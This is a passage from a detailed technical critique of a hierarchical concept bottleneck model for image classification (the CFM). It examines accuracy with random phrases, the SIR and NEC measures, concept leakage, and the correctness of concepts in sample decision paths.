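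Most of the tree's disadvantage comes from dividing the phrases among its nodes. In a second comparison, each node received as many phrases as the whole flat model, so the tree had four times as many in total. With 16 phrases per node, the tree reached 75.95% and the flat model 76.86%. With 64 per node, the tree reached 88.94% and the flat model 89.68%.

Beyond that point the tree levels off at a little over 90%, even with 512 phrases per node. With 512 linearly independent phrases, a node could reproduce any linear classifier, so training evidently doesn't find the best weights. CLIP's vectors for random phrases may be so similar that the right combination needs very large weights, and training stops before reaching them.

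Accuracy also fell as a total of 60 random phrases was divided among more nodes. A CFM with a single node, which is practically a flat model, reached 88.41%. Accuracy was 85.95% with two nodes, 71.86% with four, and 54.05% with the nine nodes of the unpruned tree, which had about seven phrases each.

A flat model's accuracy with nonsense phrases can also be made as low as the tree's. Wang and Paschke trained a flat model on 60 random phrases with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Its accuracy fell from 84.53% at a penalty strength of 0.1 to 75.84% at 0.3 and 37.29% at 0.8. They describe the tree as a structural barrier to leakage, and it does limit accuracy with nonsense phrases. But it limits accuracy with every kind of phrase, so the tree's low accuracy with nonsense is only informative when compared with its accuracy with meaningful phrases.

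### Meaningful concepts on six datasets

In Wang and Paschke's comparison with LaBo, both models started from the same candidate phrases. The table also includes the flat model and the CFM with random phrases.

| Dataset | Concepts | Linear classifier | Flat, random | LaBo | CFM, random | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 94.59% | 89.20% | 90.93% | 76.46% | 91.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 77.53% | 68.50% | 70.98% | 62.00% | 72.29% |
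| UCF-101 | 202 | 95.00% | 79.15% | 84.62% | 72.76% | 84.60% |
| CUB-200 | 400 | 71.68% | 52.23% | 65.13% | 47.08% | 65.68% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 75.25% | 68.78% | 69.86% | 64.89% | 70.79% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 73.03% | 72.82% | 72.86% | 69.61% | 72.88% |

With meaningful concepts, the CFM and LaBo are about equally accurate on every dataset. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) that takes its phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, is also close in accuracy on the four datasets where it was tested. With random phrases, the CFM is clearly less accurate than the flat model.

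Using real concepts instead of nonsense raises accuracy most for the birds, by about 13 points in the flat model and 19 in the CFM. On ImageNet, it adds almost nothing to the flat model, which has more phrases than CLIP's vectors have dimensions. The CFM gains 3.27 points there, but with nonsense it already reaches 96% of its accuracy with real concepts.

Wang and Paschke summarise these results with two measures. Semantic improvement over random concepts (SIR) is the relative gain in accuracy from using meaningful phrases:

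SIR = (accuracy with meaningful concepts − accuracy with random ones) / accuracy with random ones × 100%

The number of effective concepts (NEC), which Srivastava and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the average number of concepts a model uses to predict a class.

| Dataset | SIR, LaBo | SIR, CFM | NEC, LaBo | NEC, CFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.94% | 19.78% | 57.73 | 6.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.62% | 16.61% | 184.33 | 55.02 |
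| UCF-101 | 6.91% | 16.27% | 190.60 | 45.80 |
| CUB-200 | 24.70% | 39.50% | 357.92 | 109.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 1.57% | 9.09% | 369.36 | 92.12 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.06% | 4.70% | 868.31 | 339.18 |

They conclude that the CFM relies more on the meaning of its concepts and leaks less. Both measures have problems that weaken this conclusion.

### What SIR measures

SIR rises when a model is more accurate with real concepts, but also when it is less accurate with nonsense ones. The CFM's high SIR on CIFAR-10 comes almost entirely from the second effect. If its accuracy with real concepts had only matched LaBo's, its SIR would still have been 18.9%.

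Penalizing a flat model's weights can greatly increase its SIR. At a penalty strength of 0.8, PCBM still reached 85.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with its ConceptNet phrases, while the flat model with random phrases fell to 37.29%. Those figures give an SIR of about 130%, more than six times the CFM's. The comparison is rough because the two runs mixed two kinds of penalty in slightly different proportions. Without the penalty, PCBM's SIR was 2.19%. Its phrases came from the same source in both cases and didn't describe the images any more accurately with the penalty.

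The random baseline also varies between experiments. A four-node CFM with 60 random phrases scored 76.46% in the dataset comparison but 71.86% in the experiment on the number of nodes. Using the lower score would raise the SIR on CIFAR-10 from 19.78% to 27.5%.

The most serious problem may be the selection of concepts. The CFM uses a regression to keep the phrases most useful for classification, but Wang and Paschke describe drawing the random phrases straight from the pool, without mentioning the regression step. Their comparison of selection methods shows how much selection matters. The first row below comes from the comparison of datasets, and the other rows use meaningful candidates.

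| Phrases in the CFM | CIFAR-10 | UCF-101 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | 76.46% | 72.76% | 47.08% |
| Random choice of meaningful phrases | 81.25% | 81.79% | 57.54% |
| Most similar to the images on average | 83.79% | 80.85% | 52.08% |
| Most different from each other | 79.31% | 77.51% | 61.63% |
| LaBo's selection method | 87.18% | 83.29% | 59.71% |
| The CFM's regression | 92.26% | 85.44% | 65.79% |

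On CIFAR-10, switching from nonsense to an arbitrary choice of meaningful phrases adds about 5 points, and selecting the best meaningful phrases adds another 11. So if the random phrases did not go through this selection, more than two-thirds of the gain that SIR attributes to meaning is due to selection. On the other two datasets, the share is roughly 30% for the actions and 45% for the birds. Using the regression to select from a large pool of nonsense phrases would give a fairer baseline.

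In the third row, choosing the phrases that CLIP scores as the best match for the images works worse for the birds than choosing at random. A phrase can describe an image well and still be useless to the classifier, because a phrase that fits every bird doesn't help tell birds apart. Accuracy therefore measures how useful the phrases are for classification, not how well they describe the images.

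Even with a perfect baseline, SIR would not test individual concept names, because it is a single number for a whole set of concepts. It can be high even when a path shows several concepts that are wrong for the photograph.

### How many concepts a prediction uses

NEC is fairly easy to interpret for a flat model. In a related experiment, Wang and Paschke treat weights below 0.01 as zero, and a similar cutoff would explain why flat models with 60 concepts have an NEC of about 57. But they give no rule for counting concepts in a tree, so it is unclear which concepts count toward the CFM's NEC of 6.90 on CIFAR-10.

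The NEC of 6.90 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the description. An equal share would be 15 concepts per node, and the allocation formula gives every node at least 7.2. So 6.90 is less than the allocation of a single node, though the cat's path has three. With random phrases, the NEC was 6.90 in all three runs, which suggests that it depends on the tree and not on the trained weights.

On the birds, by contrast, the NEC is 109, higher than the formula's average of about 61 concepts per node, so the count there seems to cover more than one node.

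The tree very probably still uses fewer concepts per class than a flat model, but comparing 7 with 57 may overstate the difference several times over.

The same uncertainty affects Wang and Paschke's comparison of PCBM and the CFM on CIFAR-10, in which they added weight penalties to both and adjusted the penalties until both had the same NEC.

| NEC | PCBM | CFM |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (57 and 7) | 91.36% | 91.68% |
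| 5 | 85.85% | 90.66% |
| 3 | 84.41% | 90.61% |

This looks like the strongest result in favour of the tree, which loses only about one point while the flat model loses seven. However, the comparison is fair only if NEC counts the same thing in both models. If NEC covers a whole path, an NEC of 3 leaves about one concept for each step of the cat's path. If it covers only one node, the tree may use two or three times as many concepts as the flat model.

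The CFM needed much weaker penalties to reach these values (0.02 and 0.1, against 0.8 and 1.3), which Wang and Paschke take as a sign that the tree already isolates its concepts. But their formula divides the penalty by the number of concepts times the number of classes. This product is 600 for the flat model. If training applies the formula separately at each node, the product is only 45 for a node with 15 concepts and three children, so the same setting would penalize that node's weights about 13 times as strongly.

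### A random tree

Wang and Paschke tested the tree by replacing it with either a random tree or one built from a classifier's weights, as in NBDT. They left the rest of the method unchanged.

| Tree | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | UCF-101 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.82% | 69.97% | 81.53% | 60.44% |
| From classifier weights | 91.00% | 71.13% | 82.28% | 66.24% |
| From CLIP's image vectors | 92.26% | 72.16% | 85.44% | 65.79% |

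The random tree was the least accurate on every dataset, and its accuracy dropped by more than five points on the bird dataset. So grouping similar classes makes the nodes' decisions easier. But on CIFAR-10 the drop was only 1.44 points, and the random tree was about as accurate as LaBo.

A random tree could easily put cats with trucks and dogs with ships, but it would still give a path for every prediction, and that path would end at the right class about 91% of the time. Similar accuracy from the CLIP-based tree is therefore hardly evidence that the model has learned the category "Domesticated".

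Wang and Paschke don't report results for a random tree with random phrases. Its accuracy would probably be low, because it too would have to divide the phrases among its nodes. If so, a tree with meaningless groups would also have a high SIR, and SIR couldn't be evidence that the hierarchy makes sense. This experiment would take few resources.

### Removing components

The last experiments test versions of the CFM with parts removed or a part added. In the version without concepts, each node applies its weights directly to the 512 numbers in CLIP's image vector.

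| Model | CIFAR-10 | UCF-101 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, without tree or concepts | 94.75% | 94.52% | 72.40% |
| Tree without concepts | 94.67% | 93.73% | 72.14% |
| Full CFM | 92.26% | 85.44% | 65.79% |
| CFM without class factors | 91.72% | 81.72% | 64.84% |
| CFM without node temperatures | 91.82% | 84.65% | 62.62% |
| CFM with an extra loss at each node | 91.13% | 83.78% | 65.38% |

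Using a tree alone lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Adding concepts lowers it by a further 2 to 8 points. A tree can therefore produce accurate paths without concepts, and the concepts are there to help the reader.

The loss of accuracy also counts slightly in the CFM's favor, because it shows that the phrases hold back some of the information in the image vector on these three datasets. If the concepts let all of it through, the full model should match the version without concepts, much as the flat models on ImageNet match the linear classifier. The experiment doesn't show whether the information that gets through is what the concept names describe.

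Components with no meaning can affect accuracy about as much as the tree's groups. On the human actions dataset, removing the class factors, which the printed path probabilities leave out, lowers accuracy by 3.7 points, while replacing the tree with a random one lowers it by 3.9.

### Random strings in other concept bottlenecks

Other recent models also work well with nonsense or unrelated concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in a flat bottleneck for 100 ImageNet classes with either random strings of letters, such as "yeoxs", or words from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. Accuracy stayed above 85% in both cases.

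They call the cause the linearity problem. Like a CFM node, many models compute concept scores with one linear layer and predict classes with another, and the two together are equivalent to a single linear layer.

To fix this, Tapli and colleagues compute the scores with a small network that includes a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The layers can then no longer be reduced to a single layer. With this change, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, and results varied much more between runs.

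This makes the choice of concepts matter, but it may not make the model depend on their meaning. The small network learns to imitate the scores that SAIL, a model similar to CLIP, gives to each phrase. SAIL's scores for a large set of random strings still contain most of the information in its image vector, so if the network imitated them perfectly, the classifier would do well with nonsense again. The drop could have occurred only because scores for nonsense are hard to imitate. Tapli and colleagues call for further tests of leakage in the final version of their model.

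The paper also proposes a check that needs no trained classifier. For each image, it takes the 100 highest concept scores, turns them into probabilities with a softmax and computes the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The maximum for 100 concepts is about 4.61. On the ImageNet classes, the average was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law terms and 4.57 for random strings. Entropy is lower for relevant concepts because a few of them stand out, while nonsense phrases all match an image about equally badly. The gap was much smaller for the birds, at 4.31 for the real attributes and 4.49 for Roman law terms.

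Entropy would be a useful addition to SIR for the CFM because it doesn't depend on how well the classifier works with nonsense. Neither measure tests individual names, though.

### Measuring leakage directly

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* measures leakage directly against true concept labels, whereas replacing concepts tests for it indirectly. The paper uses two scores: concepts-task leakage (CTL) for extra information about the class, and interconcept leakage (ICL) for extra information about the other concepts. Both are based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

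Both appear in a small artificial task where the label is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. In a model trained only weakly on the concept labels, the score for the first concept strongly predicted both the label and the second concept. Its values looked more like a score for the label than a score for the concept. CTL and ICL also predicted how models would respond when someone corrected their concepts better than earlier measures did.

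A low value needs careful interpretation, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four types of concept model, with one training run per type.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model (CBM) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. The concepts carry no extra information because the prediction doesn't need it, so the model appears to have almost no leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a form of leakage, which seems right from the reader's point of view.

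A second test can detect whether a model bypasses its concept scores. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear classifier (a probe) to predict the bird species from a finished model's concept scores alone. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, it probably uses information that isn't in its scores. A CEM trained on concept labels for individual photographs reached 67.52% accuracy, while the probe reached 52.21%. A probe on the CEM's internal concept vectors reached 68.56%, so those vectors contained the information missing from the scores. For an ordinary concept bottleneck, the gap between the model and the probe on its scores was only about one point.

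The CFM has no such bypass, because its nodes receive only concept scores, but those scores may contain information beyond the named concepts. To estimate how accurately species can be identified from the concepts alone, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the human annotations of each photograph. The best one identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while common concept models exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, with one annotator per photograph, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit. A score can also legitimately record how red a wing is, while the annotation records only that it is red. But the difference is too large to attribute to the concepts without further evidence.

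They then restricted how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on, to find the source of the extra accuracy. Like Koh and colleagues, they gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels.

| Image area available to a concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.79% | 72.11% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.35% | 42.82% |
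| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.03% | 32.04% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.21% | 15.92% |

Restricting the visible area to 33 × 33 pixels lowered species accuracy by about 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Most of the class information in the unrestricted scores therefore came from the wider image. However, changing the network may have altered more than the visible area, and Saralajew and colleagues caution against reading the results as an exact breakdown. When they also trained the 33-pixel model on the species labels, the probe's species accuracy rose to 54.95% and concept accuracy fell to 70.58%.

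Even in the model that used 33-pixel patches, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts depended mostly on the head, which is often enough to recognise the species. Training on labels for individual photographs weakened this tendency.

The CFM's scores come from CLIP's vector for the whole image, so they resemble the first row of the table in this respect. Nobody appears to have computed CTL or ICL for the CFM, whose generated phrases have no true labels. But a CFM that used the bird dataset's attributes as its phrases could be compared with the dataset's annotations at each node.

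Saralajew and colleagues don't regard all leakage as harmful. They agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that a model with an incomplete set of concepts may need some leakage to work well, provided the leakage stays in a known place. For a tree, this raises the question of which nodes have leakage.

### Using a tree to locate leakage

Decision trees can help detect leakage in models with labelled concepts. Wang and Paschke cite a 2024 method by Ragkousis and Parbhoo that compares trees built on hard concepts, which are either present or absent, with trees built on soft concepts, which have graded scores.

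Suppose a tree with hard concepts sends 100 birds to the same leaf because they all have black wings and a thick beak. Sixty are crows and 40 are ravens. The hard concepts are identical for all 100, so the tree can't separate them, and the highest accuracy possible at this leaf is 60%, from labeling every bird a crow.

A tree with soft concepts might split the same group by whether the score for "black wings" is above 0.9, and then classify 85 of the 100 birds correctly. All the birds have black wings, so the concept as named can't explain the improvement. The score must also reflect something else that differs between crows and ravens, perhaps their size or the shape of their tails. The extra 25 correct answers measure the leakage at this leaf. A leaf that contains only cardinals would gain nothing from soft scores, so it would show no leakage.

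An average over the whole dataset would hide this difference between leaves. Knowing where leakage occurs also lets researchers change only the affected part of the tree, for example by adding a concept that separates crows from ravens.

The graded scores may also include detail about the named property that a yes or no leaves out. If ravens have blacker wings than crows, part of the improvement comes from that difference. The method can't separate this from leakage without more detailed labels.

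Applying it to the CFM would require true labels for each phrase and a cutoff score above which a phrase counts as present. CLIP's cosines have no natural cutoff. For instance, Wang and Paschke show a score of 0.16 both for "colored cue ball markings" on a photograph of bowling, where the phrase is wrong, and for "iridescent green wing coverts" on a bird that does have greenish feathers.

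## Individual decision paths and the wrong concepts in them

Wang and Paschke discuss the paths of five images besides the cat, and print four of these paths step by step. They chose the four to illustrate good and bad matches between concepts and images, so the share of wrong concepts in them cannot be used to estimate how often CFM paths contain wrong concepts.

| Image and path probability | Step to | Transition probability | Listed concepts |
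|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling, correct, 99.90% | Sports and Athletic Events | 99.99% | ball trajectory on lane (0.25), spherical ball kicked by player (0.19), rider's legs bent at knees (0.18) |
| | bowling | 99.91% | ten-pin setup (0.30), bowler's side-on stance (0.21), colored cue ball markings (0.16) |
| Clean and jerk, correct, 98.77% | Personal Actions and Instrument Play | 98.85% | standing musician posture (0.16), padded weightlifting bench support (0.15), child-sized cleaning tool (0.15) |
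| | Physical Activities | 100.00% | waist-level prop manipulation (0.15), climbing-specific grip technique (0.15), climbing shoes with rubber soles (0.14) |
| | clean and jerk | 99.92% | weight plates visible on barbell (0.28), weightlifting platform mat (0.19), weightlifting barbell with weighted plates (0.18) |
| Painted bunting, correct, 98.96% | Songbirds & Passerines | 100.00% | songbird vocal sac presence (0.20), songbird wing feather pattern (0.14), bright chestnut throat (0.14) |
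| | Colorful and Varied Perching Birds | 98.99% | large stout bill (0.22), glossy black back feathers (0.21), glossy black wings and back (0.18) |
| | painted bunting | 99.97% | two phrases about iridescent wing coverts, one "green" and one "golden-green" (both 0.16) |
| Parking meter, classified as reel, 68.69% | Objects & Structures | 100.00% | rows of stop knobs (0.41), series of tall vertical piers (0.39), waist-level fit (0.36) |
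| | Everyday Objects & Apparel | 69.24% | tactical utility belt (0.22), graduated fluid chamber (0.18), side-tied bottom strings (0.17) |
| | reel | 99.21% | designed for manual operation (0.43), stick extending lengthwise (0.31), tapered cooking depth (0.24) |

### What the listed numbers measure

The numbers in brackets are most likely activations, although the original table also labels them as weights. Wang and Paschke describe the phrases as the most activated ones, and every list is sorted from highest to lowest. The two similar phrases about green wing coverts both have 0.16, as we would expect from cosines, whereas training could easily give them very different weights.

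The numbers are probably not contributions to the logarithm of the probability ratio between two branches. The step to "Physical Activities" has a printed probability of 100.00%, which means at least 99.995%. This would require contributions in favour of this branch over any other to add up to at least 9.9, but the three listed numbers add up to 0.44. If they were the largest contributions, the node would need at least 68 more concepts contributing 0.14 each, whereas the nodes for this dataset had an average budget of about 50 concepts in the accuracy experiments.

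The last step for the painted bunting lists only two phrases, but the allocation formula would give that node more than 20, so a ranking by activation should include a third. A cutoff just below 0.14, the lowest number in the table, would explain why there isn't one, but Wang and Paschke don't mention a cutoff.

If the numbers are activations, they show how well CLIP matched each phrase to the image, but not how the node weighted it.

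### Bowling

Of the six phrases for the bowling photograph, "ball trajectory on lane" and "ten-pin setup" fit it well. Wang and Paschke point out that "colored cue ball markings" refers to billiards. "Spherical ball kicked by player" also describes another sport, soccer, and "rider's legs bent at knees" describes riding, so at least half of the phrases are about other sports. "Bowler's side-on stance" may come from cricket, where "side-on" is a standard description of a bowler's action. The photograph belongs to UCF-101, a collection of human actions that has classes for all four of these other sports.

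The soccer and riding phrases may still be useful at the root, which only has to separate sports from other activities. A photograph of bowling probably matches a phrase about soccer better than a photograph of violin playing does, so a phrase can be reasonable evidence for the branch even when it is false of the image.

The cue ball phrase appears at the node that separates bowling from other sports, where it would naturally be evidence for billiards. It may have a weight that counts against bowling. If so, the node uses the phrase correctly, and it would be wrong to read the list of activated concepts as a list of reasons for the prediction.

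### Clean and jerk

The clean and jerk is a weightlifting movement in which the athlete lifts a barbell to the shoulders and then overhead. The last step of the path lists three phrases about barbells and weightlifting mats, and Wang and Paschke point out that two of them match the photograph. They also note that two phrases at the root, "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool", don't match it. They don't discuss the middle step, which lists a climbing grip, climbing shoes and "waist-level prop manipulation", a phrase vague enough to describe almost anything a person does with an object.

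Wang and Paschke suggest that the concepts near the leaf may matter more for the final classification, because the prediction was correct despite the poor concepts higher up. The example only weakly supports this. The path probability is a product of the probabilities at each node, so a low probability at the root would have lowered it no matter how good the barbell phrases were. The root and the middle node both gave the correct branch a high probability because the weighted sum of all their activations separated the branches, even though their most activated phrases were wrong for the photograph. A node can also separate branches with random phrases.

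### The painted bunting

The photograph shows a bird with a blue head and a red breast, but neither feature appears in the path. Wang and Paschke acknowledge this, and add that painted buntings do have greenish back feathers. They don't comment on the step before, which lists "glossy black wings and back". The next step lists green wing coverts, the small feathers that cover the base of the flight feathers. Taken literally, the two steps describe the wings as both glossy black and iridescent green.

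"Songbird vocal sac presence" has the highest activation at the root, but songbirds have no vocal sacs. Frogs do, while birds sing with the syrinx, an organ deep in the chest. The phrase may have a high score because it contains the word "songbird" and the photograph shows one. The phrase is false for any songbird, so this problem differs from the missing blue head, which a better choice of concepts could add.

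### The belted kingfisher

Wang and Paschke show a belted kingfisher that the model classified correctly, with the path "Songbirds & Passerines", "Colorful & Varied Perching", then "Belted Kingfisher". They point out that the model activated the concept "orange streaks", which are absent from the image. They also list "vocal sac" as a concept that reflects the bird's visible attributes, although kingfishers have no vocal sac.

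The "orange streaks" concept is wrong for this photograph, but it could be roughly right for some belted kingfishers, since females have a rusty band across the belly and males don't. The concept's activation can change from one photograph to the next.

The label "Songbirds & Passerines" is wrong for every kingfisher. Passerines, which include the songbirds, are the order Passeriformes, while kingfishers belong to Coraciiformes. But the tree has only one path to each leaf, so every correct prediction of a belted kingfisher passes through the node with this label.

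The taxonomic claim comes from the language model, which named the group once clustering had formed it. Most of the 200 species in the dataset are passerines, so the name probably fits most of the group's members. A more cautious name, such as "mostly small land birds", would remove the error without changing any prediction. Removing the orange streaks from the path would require a different concept, or a model that scores the existing one more accurately.

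### The misclassified picture

Wang and Paschke use the TinyImageNet picture to argue that a path can show that a prediction is unreliable. Their paper is inconsistent about which class the model predicted. The picture's caption describes a reel misclassified as a parking meter, while the table gives the true class as parking meter and the prediction as reel. The table is more likely to be right, because its path ends at "reel" with 68.69%. Parking meter could have been the prediction only with a class factor more than twice as large.

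At the second step of this path, the model gave a probability of 69.24% to "Everyday Objects & Apparel" and 30.76% to "Structures & Vehicles", while each of the three correct paths had a probability above 98%. A person who checked predictions with low path probabilities would have caught this error.

It is less clear that the path identifies where the error happened, because Wang and Paschke don't state which branch contains the parking meter class. If it is under "Structures & Vehicles", the error happened at the second step, where the path shows that the model was uncertain. If it is under "Everyday Objects & Apparel", that step was correct. A reader would then have suspected the wrong step, because the error happened at the last one, where the model gave "reel" 99.21% and the parking meter's path probability was at most about 0.5%.

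The uncertainty may also come from the names of the groups rather than the picture. A parking meter is both an everyday object and a fixture on a street, so even a clear photograph of one could go either way. For their NBDT, Wan and colleagues measured the entropy of the probabilities at each node and looked for ImageNet photographs with a large gap between the most and least certain nodes. About half of these photographs contained content that could support more than one label, such as two different objects. This suggests that one uncertain step among confident ones can indicate an ambiguous image, but it doesn't measure how often such predictions are wrong.

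Wang and Paschke also count the poorly matching concepts, which describe things like a pipe organ, a syringe, a bikini and a wok, as a sign that the prediction was unreliable. But the clean and jerk path also has poor concepts at two of its three steps, and that prediction was correct. The activations are not a better sign, since the misclassified picture has the highest in the table, up to 0.43, while the highest in the correct paths is 0.30, for "ten-pin setup".

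According to Wang and Paschke, it would be harder to see which distinction caused the error in a flat model. The CFM prints the split at each branching point automatically, but anyone with a class tree can get the same kind of split from a flat model by adding up its probabilities for the classes in each group and comparing the totals.

Knab and colleagues describe a more useful form of debugging, in which a person determines whether a concept bottleneck detected the wrong concepts or made a wrong prediction from correct ones. The published path doesn't allow this, because it lists only three phrases per node and omits their weights for each branch.

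One error can't show whether low path probability is a good warning. In the accuracy experiments, the CFM classified 70.79% of TinyImageNet pictures correctly, which leaves about 2,900 errors among the 10,000 test pictures. The warning would be valuable if most of these errors had low path probabilities and most correct predictions had high ones. If a thousand of the errors had path probabilities above 95%, the warning would miss them. Wang and Paschke could check this with probabilities their model already computes.

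### Where the wrong concepts come from

Several causes can produce a wrong concept in a path, and a single phrase may have more than one.

The display always lists the phrases with the highest activations at a node, even if none of them is true of the image. At the middle step for the clean and jerk, the listed phrases have activations of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.14. No phrase at that node seems to fit the photograph very well, and the climbing phrases are listed only because the others scored lower. A display that could leave the list empty would avoid this, but it would need a cutoff for each phrase.

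**Each node inherits phrases from all the classes below it.** Billiards and bowling are both sports, so their phrases can appear at the same node. Nodes closer to the root combine phrases from a wider range of unrelated activities, which fits the pattern in the clean and jerk path.

**CLIP compares the whole image with the whole phrase.** Wang and Paschke give this as the likely reason for the orange streaks. CLIP can give a phrase about coloured balls a fairly high score because the photograph shows indoor games and balls, without finding a cue ball. TinyImageNet pictures are only 64 × 64 pixels, which may make the match worse because small parts are hard to recognise.

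**Words in class names can lead the language model to write wrong concepts.** Wang and Paschke suspect that "child-sized cleaning tool" appeared because of the word "clean" in "clean and jerk". If so, the error arose when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the phrase, because CLIP doesn't receive the class name when it scores a photograph. That is possible, but UCF-101 also has a class for mopping floors, and a training image of a child with a mop would explain both "child-sized" and "cleaning". The phrase could then have reached the root along with everything else written for that class.

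Yang and colleagues found a clearer case of the same problem in LaBo. When they asked GPT-3 about the flower called "bird of paradise", it described birds. They changed the prompt to deal with this.

The regression chooses a node's concepts by how well they separate classes, so it can keep phrases that are untrue of the images and omit true, obvious features. With the settings for the bird dataset, a node with 51 species gets about 61 concepts, or roughly 1.2 per species. If green wing coverts were enough to distinguish the painted bunting from the other species at its node, adding the blue head and red breast would not have improved the separation. An explanation that left out the bird's most striking colours would then be a normal result of the method.

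### What people found when they checked the concepts

Yang and colleagues asked people to rate LaBo's concepts on eleven datasets, a much broader sample than a few selected paths. For each dataset, they drew 20 classes at random and took the five concepts with the largest weights for each class. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each concept.

Workers scored each concept on two measures, factuality and groundability. For factuality, they saw ten images of the class and selected those that the concept described. For groundability, they did the same with the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for the concept, whatever their class. Each score is the share of images selected.

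| Version of LaBo, average of eleven datasets | Factuality |
|---|---|
| Full method | 24.0% |
| Concepts chosen at random from the candidates | 22.8% |

On average, workers found that a concept described only two or three of ten images of its own class. Groundability was also low, at 22.5% when the concepts were chosen at random and lower with the full method.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the concepts are largely factual and that CLIP can ground them. Some of the low scores are due to the images rather than the concepts. A true description of a badger's legs fails if grass hides them, and Yang and colleagues note that the low resolution of the CIFAR images made the task harder. Other concepts could never match any photograph. One of the three most heavily weighted concepts for the Arctic tern concerns where it breeds, which nobody can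 see in a photograph. Workers marked 4.8% of the full method's concepts as non-visual and 8.0% as nonsensical, and 10.2% contained words they didn't know.

The comparison with random choice is especially relevant to the CFM. Yang and colleagues report that LaBo's selection method, which favours distinctive and varied concepts, produced more specific phrases that were harder for CLIP to match to images. Their averages therefore show a trade-off between factuality and groundability. On ImageNet, however, the selection method improved both, and LaBo's concepts scored higher than phrases from WordNet or Wikipedia.

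The CFM's regression also favours phrases that separate classes, so it may have a similar trade-off. Nobody appears to have run this rating task on the CFM, whose displayed paths use newly generated phrases.

Even a high groundability score wouldn't guarantee correct paths. If the ten images CLIP ranks highest for "colored cue ball markings" all show billiards, the phrase has a perfect score, but it can still be among the three most activated phrases for a photograph of bowling. This is possible because groundability is measured only on a phrase's top-ranked images, while the phrase can appear in the path for any image. To test paths directly, researchers would have to show people a random sample of images with their listed concepts and ask which concepts are visible.

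### Linking a concept to a place in the image

Wang and Paschke suggest using models that match phrases to image regions, or object detectors that locate named things. VLG-CBM, the 2024 model of Srivastava and colleagues, already uses open-domain object detectors, which can search for things described in free text. A detector makes a concept such as "cue ball" easier to check because it marks the area where it detected the ball, and a person can look there.

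A detector would help more with phrases that refer to something with a location, such as "Weight plates visible on barbell". "Designed for manual operation", which has the highest number in the table, doesn't refer to any part of the picture. Phrases like this would have to be removed or rewritten first. A detector can also be wrong, but its errors would be easier to see than the ones it replaces.

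The problem also occurs in models other than CLIP. The survey by Knab and colleagues cites earlier work that lists the spatial grounding of concepts among the key challenges for concept-based models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, 2025) tested whether changing features that are irrelevant to a concept alters the model's prediction of that concept. It did in many models used in practice, because their concept predictors couldn't always tell distinct concepts apart.

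A similar test would suit the CFM, which computes every activation from one vector for the whole image. A researcher could cover the painted bunting's wings and measure the score for "iridescent green wing coverts", then cover the background instead. If the score fell by the same amount in both cases, it would not be specific to the wings. The test would also show whether a phrase is active because the property is in the image or just happens to be true of it.

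### Testing the name of a node

The kingfisher shows that the names of the nodes need testing as well as the concepts. The test that Wan and colleagues used to check the name of their animal and vehicle node has four steps:

1. Propose a meaning for the node, such as "animal or vehicle", from WordNet or by looking at the classes on each side.
2. Collect images of classes that the network has never seen but that fit the proposed meaning, such as elephants.
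3. Send each image through the node and record which child it selects.
4. Calculate how often the child matches the proposed meaning, and try another meaning if the share is low.

The unseen classes are essential because a node trained on cats and trucks can separate the two without representing animals in general. If it also sends elephants to the side with the cats, the name "animal" describes more than the node's training classes. The fourth step should use a new set of images for each new meaning, because a researcher who tries enough meanings on the same images will eventually find one that fits by chance.

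Wan and colleagues also took a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested four of its nodes on images from TinyImageNet. They compared the nodes with an ordinary ResNet18 by checking whether the ResNet18's predicted class belonged to the right group.

| Proposed meaning | Unseen classes | ResNet18 | NBDT node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
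| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

Wan and colleagues take the NBDT's higher figures as evidence that it learned the general categories better. Part of the difference may come from how the two models were compared. An NBDT node has only two options, so it would be right about half the time on a balanced set of images by guessing. The ordinary network chooses among all ten classes, so it can answer "frog" or "ship" when the test is about carnivores and ungulates.

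"Animal or vehicle" fits its split well enough to be informative, although a quarter of the images went to the wrong side. "Placental or vertebrate" is close to chance, and the name is faulty because placental mammals are vertebrates. WordNet supplies each side's name separately, so the two names can overlap.

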